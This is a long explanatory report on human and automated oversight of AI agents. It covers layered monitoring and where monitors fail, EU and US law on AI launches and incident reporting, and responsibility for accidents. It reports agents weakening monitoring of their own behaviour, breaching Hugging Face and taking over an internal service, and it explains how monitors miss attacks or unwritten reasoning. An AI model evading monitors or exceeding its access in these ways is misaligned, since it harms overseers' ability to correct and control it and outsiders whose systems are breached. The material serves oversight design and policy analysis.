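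Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be partly right, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or a correction (32 percent). Another 17 percent interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The higher rate therefore shows that experienced users are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous action.

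Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who rely on an agent get less practice at the work they need to understand to judge the agent. They also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training will reward the agent for sounding confident. The agent would then become harder to supervise without anyone intending it.

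Their paper is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from programmers' accounts of boredom. Mitchell and colleagues answer the possible objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine judge pages, whereas people using an agent authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers became less careful with practice within a single session, which suggests another reason to doubt that people will adapt.

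### When each step looks harmless

Even a user who reads every request carefully can miss a harm that comes from several requests combined. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a sales report loads slowly. The agent asks to copy the customer database into a test folder, which is a sensible precaution. An hour later it asks to let an outside testing service read the folder, because the service needs sample files. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they give an outside company the customers' personal details.

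To catch this when the second request arrived, the user would have to remember what was in the folder, perhaps after approving 40 other requests. A longer prompt might help, but users who are clicking through prompts may not read it.

The harm can also depend on a fact that isn't in the request. Uploading code to a private company project is routine, while uploading it to a public one may reveal secrets, and the command can look the same. Anthropic's auto mode now checks whether the destination is public before it allows the upload. Software can make this check every time, whereas a person might have to leave the conversation and look it up.

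Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But an agent can depart from even a good plan, so a user who approves one still needs a way to find out when this happens.

Faults are harder to notice in time when one person oversees many agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. Every day, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of continuous work for each researcher. Nobody can follow that much work as it happens while also doing their own job.

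### What automated monitors add

An automated monitor avoids the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and it can compare an agent's latest action with everything the agent did earlier. But a monitor that can understand a long and complicated task may itself be an expensive AI model.

OpenAI saves computing power by screening in layers. Small detectors first examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to people, who are subject to OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule.

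An invented example shows why the layers help. Suppose agents complete 100,000 tasks a day and do something seriously wrong in ten of them. The first layer catches nine of the ten but also flags 2 percent of the harmless tasks, or about 2,000 false alarms. The investigators then dismiss 98 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the real cases. People receive about 48 cases instead of about 2,000, and those 48 include eight of the ten real cases, while the other two are missed.

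OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At the same ratio, monitoring that use would cost about $480 a day. That is enough to tempt a company to skip monitoring for work that seems safe, as OpenAI did with the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach.

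Agents can also take over some of the routine work of supervising a training run. OpenAI estimates that they succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 35 percent for launching runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The 79 percent doesn't measure the share of faults the agents would catch. If one run in 20 develops a fault, an agent that always reports that everything is fine will be right about 95 percent of runs without catching any faults.

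The figure also depends on which tasks staff chose to give the agents, and according to iXBT, OpenAI cautioned that this choice may have changed as the models improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. A training run can also go smoothly in the technical sense while the model learns something terrible, as GPT-2 did overnight in 2019.

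### Where monitors fall short

False alarms are the most familiar weakness. In the invented example, five out of six cases that reach a person are false alarms, so the reviewer could easily get used to dismissing them. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training tasks. A company can make the monitor less sensitive, but then the monitor will miss more real cases. Uber faced the same choice when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

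Even a good monitor misses some attacks. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work to see whether auto mode would catch them. After Anthropic strengthened the system, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo had designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves.

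Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing it down, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do more unwritten reasoning than its predecessor could. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective and models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's first layer already examines internal activity instead of written reasoning, but its investigators still use the written reasoning when it is available.

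The monitor can also stop working. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour. This raises again Bainbridge's question of who notices when the alarm fails. A company can run the monitor where the agents have no permission to change it, and stop the agents whenever the monitor stops reporting. Reactor staff similarly stop loading fuel when a neutron detector fails. The company can also send the monitor a harmless imitation of bad behaviour every few minutes and check that it raises an alert.

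### Dividing the work

Software is better suited than a person to continuous watching. It can compare every action with the agent's permissions and stop the agent when a delay of seconds matters. Bainbridge argued that a process which can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, because it can delete a database in less time than a person needs to read the command.

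People are better suited to work that requires judgement and allows time to think. They can decide beforehand what an agent must never do, assess its plan, investigate an unusual alert and choose whether to restart. They also notice problems that nobody set up the software to detect. OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, although none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and a volunteer refused to approve the malicious code from AISI's runaway test. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety specialists too often treat the variability of human behaviour as a fault to eliminate, even though many of their own solutions depend on it.

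Handling routine cases prepares an overseer for difficult ones. If software handles every routine case, the overseer will see only the difficult ones and have little experience to draw on. Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

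Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar exercises for people who supervise agents, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. They also propose that overseers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. An organisation can track whether reviews are getting quicker while the approval rate stays the same. This might reveal fading attention, but managers could also misuse it to push people to work faster.

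They also propose planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. The proposal is compatible with this warning if overseers know that some errors are planted and learn afterwards which ones. They can then judge the agent by its real mistakes and still have a reason to keep looking for errors.

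For the invoice agent, the software would check every payment against the agent's limits and immediately stop any that exceeded them. The safety monitor would investigate alerts, compare a sample of finished invoices with the originals and look for planted errors, rather than stare at a screen for eight hours. They would swap tasks with a colleague during the shift. The clerk would work out what the company owed on some invoices before seeing the agent's figure. Once a day, the team would practise stopping the agent and completing its work by hand.

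## What does the law require before and during a launch?

The law requires almost nothing in the example roster for the invoice agent. A company that launches a trading algorithm or a driverless car must follow its industry's start-up rules. For most other AI systems, the duties come from a few newer texts, which mostly apply to public releases or certain high-stakes uses. Some of the strictest duties have not yet taken effect.

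### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on human oversight apply only to *high-risk* systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The second is AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that pays invoices or writes code would normally fall into neither group, however much access its owner gave it.

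*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

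The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness probably helps little, since the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer cannot act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law may waive this for police and border authorities.

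Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not require anyone to be present when the system starts. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough evidence of oversight. A roster would be better evidence because it records who was watching at a given hour and who could have stopped the system.

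Deployers must suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. This is close to stop authority, but the duty falls on the organisation, so an individual overseer may still need a manager's permission to stop the system. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system in their workplace.

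Article 60 allows providers to test Annex III systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. *Recital 141* explains the safeguards. The provider submits a testing plan to the national authority, registers the test and, except in law enforcement, obtains the participants' consent. The provider and deployer divide their responsibilities in a written agreement, and competent staff oversee the test. People must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, limits a test to six months, which can be extended once by another six.

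These tests are the nearest thing in the Act to a supervised start, but they are optional. A provider that is satisfied with its laboratory results can put its system on the market without running them. In July 2026 the EU added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars, trains and aircraft.

After release, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including its interactions with other AI systems where relevant, under Article 72 in the European Commission's amended text. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 days if someone has died and two days for widespread or especially severe incidents, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Post Market Monitoring Guide*.

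### What does not yet bind

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The law firm CMS says the duties were postponed because technical standards and guidance were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities.

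So in December 2026, the Act does not yet require a company that ranks job applicants with AI to assign anyone to oversee the system. A hospital using AI in a medical device has until August 2028, though the existing law on medical devices already applies. Article 72 has little practical effect before these dates because it is meant to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan. If it publishes on that date, some providers will have three months to use the guidance.

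Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will come under the new rules only if their design later changes significantly. A provider therefore has some reason to launch just before the deadline rather than just after. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's analysis, says the amendment clarifies which systems qualify for this grace period.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

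Models such as Claude and GPT come under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must assess the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable under criteria the company set in advance. The company sends the AI Office a report on the model but does not need the office's approval for the release. The code also requires the company to assign responsibility for managing these risks. The code mentions staged access, such as starting with vetted users, as one possible safety measure.

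The code covers risks during development as well as after release. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the code and the Californian and New York laws all require developers to plan for risks from internal use and report on their safeguards and any remaining risk. The guide recommends a new report whenever a company deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Under that approach, giving Anthropic's staff Mythos Preview would itself have triggered a report.

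It is uncertain how far the code applies to a research model that a company never intends to release, because the AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. This exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it is not yet binding. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

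*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) share many definitions. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold doesn't measure ability, so a very capable model that was trained efficiently could fall below it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

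Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk* and to follow it. The term covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

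The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. But the company decides what the review involves and who signs it, so having one executive read a summary might satisfy the law.

Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the developer can set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. Mythos Preview's period of internal use lasted six weeks, so a model could begin and finish this period between two quarterly summaries. The public will not see the summaries. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments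 from the public disclosure requirements.

The company must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a model. Both laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. The report is therefore not required for first use by staff or for a test in another company's environment. Neither law requires a wait between publication and release.

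#### Incident reports

California requires a developer to report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. New York will require a report within 72 hours of the developer deciding that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Because reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, it is harder for a developer to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

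The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

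On the published facts, California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The breach caused no reported injuries, and the known damage was nowhere close to $1 billion. The agents also wrote openly about what they were doing, so it is doubtful that they deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. The later cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring come closer to requiring a report, but they would still have to involve both deception and increased catastrophic risk.

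#### Whistleblowers

California forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

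The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a safety monitor but might exclude a programmer who starts training runs, even though programmers are often the first to see that something is wrong. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill no longer protects contractors, which matters because outside companies build and run some evaluations. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations.

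The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general employment law. From 2027, New York will require large developers to file a statement naming three people who can answer the regulator's questions. The law gives these people no role in supervising a model.

### The June 2026 executive order

The US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 these three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's AI testing centre access to models before release. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments by then, but no statute gives it a permanent legal basis.

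President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the order to the arrival of models, including Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software weaknesses by themselves.

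The order directs several agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

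The White House announced on 3 August that the detailed framework was final, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A developer that has not seen the framework can hardly plan a launch around it. More than two months after the announcement, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

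#### Does the order work as licensing?

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Several critics consider the clause misleading because of two events in June. According to Conner, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) thought this "chaotic" restriction might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

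Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and did not want this process to become the long-term default. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes the two cases as proof that the order had created an involuntary approval system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

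The main opposing legal argument, published in Just Security, is that the administration could not impose a permit system without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. That seems right about the order itself, but the Commerce Department had a separate power to restrict Anthropic's models and used it. A company that expects the government might pull its model after launch has a strong reason to accept a review beforehand, whatever the order calls that review.

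Both cases happened before the framework was finished, so they are better evidence of the administration's willingness to intervene than of how the framework works. For the few companies with the most capable models, the threat behind the order can have an effect similar to that of a licensing law, although the order is not one. OpenAI's limited release was also a staged launch, but it had no published criteria for moving to the next stage.

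The order does not cover activations before its 30-day window, which precedes release to partners. By then the model has been trained and probably used internally. The tests concern cyber abilities, so they might not reveal a model that behaves recklessly during ordinary work.

### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version requires senior officials to review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

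The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon's development. Fielding requires a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In the development review, they check whether the planned design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By the fielding review, the military must have shown through realistic testing that the weapon works as intended.

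These are two clear hold points, and the first comes before the department commits to building the weapon. But the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It exempts some weapons, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive is also the department's own policy, so the department can change it without Congress.

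### The rules compared

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Must a named person oversee the start? | Must the launch be staged? | Must a failure be reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer must assign overseers, but not specifically for the start | No | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No, but the company must allocate responsibility | No, staged access is an option | Serious incidents |
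| California SB 53 | In force | No | No | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No | No | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed, with the framework unpublished | No | No, but government access may come first | No duty under the voluntary framework |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Defense Department policy | No, but senior officials must approve | Two reviews | Under separate military rules |

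### Should the law cover training and evaluation?

None of the civilian rules in the table requires a particular person to watch a training run or evaluation, or the developer to show beforehand that it can stop one. Yet the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic both happened during evaluations.

Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of US law and policy at the legal research organisation LawAI, says voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious cases and more visibility into internal deployment. The events of July support mandatory reporting, since Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that can choose what to disclose may also leave out minor cases that would have warned others.

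Opponents of government vetting worry about the power it creates. The James Madison Institute argues that if officials can keep a company from earning revenue, they can demand concessions, including control over what a model may say. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that the executive order gives the government a role in choosing partners, which the administration could use against companies it is in conflict with. RANE adds that limits on release and export could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. These arguments concern release, but requiring approval for training could give officials even more power, because they could delay the research itself.

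Requiring permission or reports for tests also raises practical objections. Developers run many evaluations at once, often with safeguards deliberately switched off, and a regulator could not examine each one in advance. If every test needed permission, companies might run fewer tests and find fewer faults. A reporting duty could also discourage a company from looking closely, because it would have to report only the problems it noticed. A detailed report of how a model broke out of a sandbox could help an attacker, so regulators would have to protect it.

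These objections are much stronger against licensing than against a narrow duty to report. The law could require a developer to tell the authorities whenever its model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if the damage is small. This would have covered the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic without giving an official the power to block a training run. Because a duty to report gives developers a reason not to look for breaches, the law could also require live monitoring of any run in which a model has both tools and a possible route to the internet.

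A second duty could require developers to record who is watching such a run, who can stop it and when they last tested the stop. Keeping this record would take little time compared with preparing the run, but it could become a formality unless someone inspected the records. Both duties should depend on what the model can reach, not on how much computing power its developer used to train it.

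## Who is held responsible when oversight is skipped?

Suppose the invoice agent from the example roster prepares a payment for ten times what the company owes a supplier. The accounts clerk has approved 60 correct payments that day and approves this one too. The safety monitor would normally have checked it, but a manager has sent her to help with another project. The supplier goes bankrupt a week later, and the company can't recover the overpayment.

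Several people are responsible for this loss, but in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses, based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

| Sense | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Who or what helped bring about the harm? | The agent, its programmers, the clerk and the manager |
| Role | Who had the duty to prevent it? | The clerk, the safety monitor and whoever should have replaced her |
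| Legal | Who can a court punish or order to pay? | Probably the company, if the loss harms anyone else |
| Moral | Who owes an explanation, and perhaps deserves blame? | The clerk and the manager, but not equally |

An AI system can cause harm and be given tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it can't have duties, be legally liable or deserve blame. No legal system treats it as a person, and they think it can't choose to act differently.

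Almost any accident has many causes, so causing harm is not enough for blame either. It is fair to ask people for their reasons if they helped cause the harm, could have acted otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. They are to blame only if they also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. The duty must be clear, achievable and compatible with their other work. The manager made the safety monitor's duty impossible by giving her a second job at the same time.

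To be liable for negligence, the most common basis for legal claims over harm in English and American law, a defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care and broken it, and this must have caused the harm. A crime usually also requires intention, knowledge or recklessness.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He started from the premise that a person is responsible only if she has control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who has control. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because the owner had no reason to expect that.

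This division works less well for a machine that learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. Such errors are unavoidable in reinforcement learning, because the machine improves by trying things that may fail. Human supervision may not help if the machine is too fast or has information that the supervisor lacks. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

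One of his premises only partly fits today's AI models. He expected useful machines to keep learning while they worked, but a company can freeze a model and test that exact version before releasing it. Even a frozen model's behaviour is hard to predict, so the rest of his argument has some force.

The best reply to Matthias is in his own footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He treats this as a separate issue, but it is the main one when a company launches an AI system. OpenAI may not have been able to predict that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but it knew that it was testing their ability to attack software, and it chose the barriers between them and the internet. A company that is less able to predict a system's actions owes more care when deciding to start it.

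Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four problems, a gap in culpability, where nobody is to blame. Second, people may be unable to explain their own decisions, as when a doctor relies on a diagnosis she doesn't understand. Third, public bodies may be unable to explain their decisions to citizens. Fourth, engineers and managers may not see preventing harm as part of their job, or may lack the means or motivation to do it. This last problem is the closest to skipped oversight, and a company can look for it before anything goes wrong.

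They also point out that culpability gaps are older than AI. In any large organisation, so many people may contribute to a bad result that nobody seems to deserve the blame.

Kiener (2025) argues, against Matthias, that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the same harm. This seems to describe the Hugging Face breach better. The people who chose the safeguards, let the run continue after the alert of 27 June and approved the restart all have decisions to explain. But if each of them can blame the others, an abundance of responsibility can have the same practical result as a gap.

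*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the harder case of an agent that keeps running after its owner has died, or whose owner hides behind anonymous companies. It suggests finding ways to hold the agent itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. That may eventually be necessary, but it wasn't needed in the main incidents of 2026, because investigators could identify the organisations that ran the agents.

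### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how too much blame can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

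One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

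Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on this type of aircraft, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish adds that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that has officially malfunctioned.

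The person nearest to an accident may really be at fault. Porter and colleagues accept that the operator of the Uber test car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, had been negligent. They object that she alone carried criminal liability, although Uber's engineering failures also contributed to the crash.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that people are most likely to blame the operator when an accident becomes public immediately, while its causes are still unclear. Her article is about public blame in the United States, so it doesn't show that courts make the same mistake.

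The clerk in the invoice example could easily become a moral crumple zone. The records show that she approved the payment, but they may not show the manager's decision to move the safety monitor. Yet her mistake was predictable, since most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment also approved a dangerous command.

### Knight Capital's missed server

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake installing new software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows how a regulator can treat a skipped launch check as a breach of duty by the company.

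Knight was preparing for a new trading programme that would begin that morning at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, the firm moved the part of the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

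Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Installing the code in stages didn't help, because nobody checked that each stage was complete. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check the installation.

The firm still had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

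Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool could not stop the orders, and it didn't show the firm's limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. It removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too. This shows why a team should rehearse rollback before a launch. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

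#### How the SEC established a breach

The SEC brought the case against Knight, not the technician. It relied on a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct market access to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The rule doesn't require a second technician to check new software, but the SEC reasoned that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the losses. It concluded that Knight's system was not reasonably designed because it lacked such a procedure and other basic controls.

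This reasoning avoids much of the difficulty of finding one guilty person. The SEC did not have to show that the technician was careless or that any manager had foreseen the accident. It found that Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss, by operating without adequate controls.

The order also criticises Knight for learning too little from earlier mistakes. In October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally trading on test data. It fixed that problem but did not check more broadly whether its controls could stop mistaken orders. OpenAI's leaders responded similarly in July 2026, when they treated the agents' takeover of an internal service as a software fault and repaired it.

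Knight agreed, without admitting or denying the findings, to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying. The SEC found that the wording was an unintentional drafting error but still treated the certification as a violation by the firm.

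The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost. A firm that bears most of the loss from its own mistake has a strong reason to prevent the next one, even if the penalty is small. AI companies often don't bear that loss, because their agents' mistakes can harm outsiders instead, so the law may have to provide more of the incentive.

### Investigations of the Hugging Face breach

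American authorities had no similar rule about AI evaluations to apply after the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026, Alabama and 14 other states with Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. They demanded that it preserve its records and stop the tests that led to the hack until it could show it was able to run them safely, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (2026).

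On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced an investigation into OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). His office issued a subpoena, which is a legal demand for evidence, not a charge. The subpoena covers OpenAI's safety procedures, records of the models' behaviour and an account of all the damage, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*.

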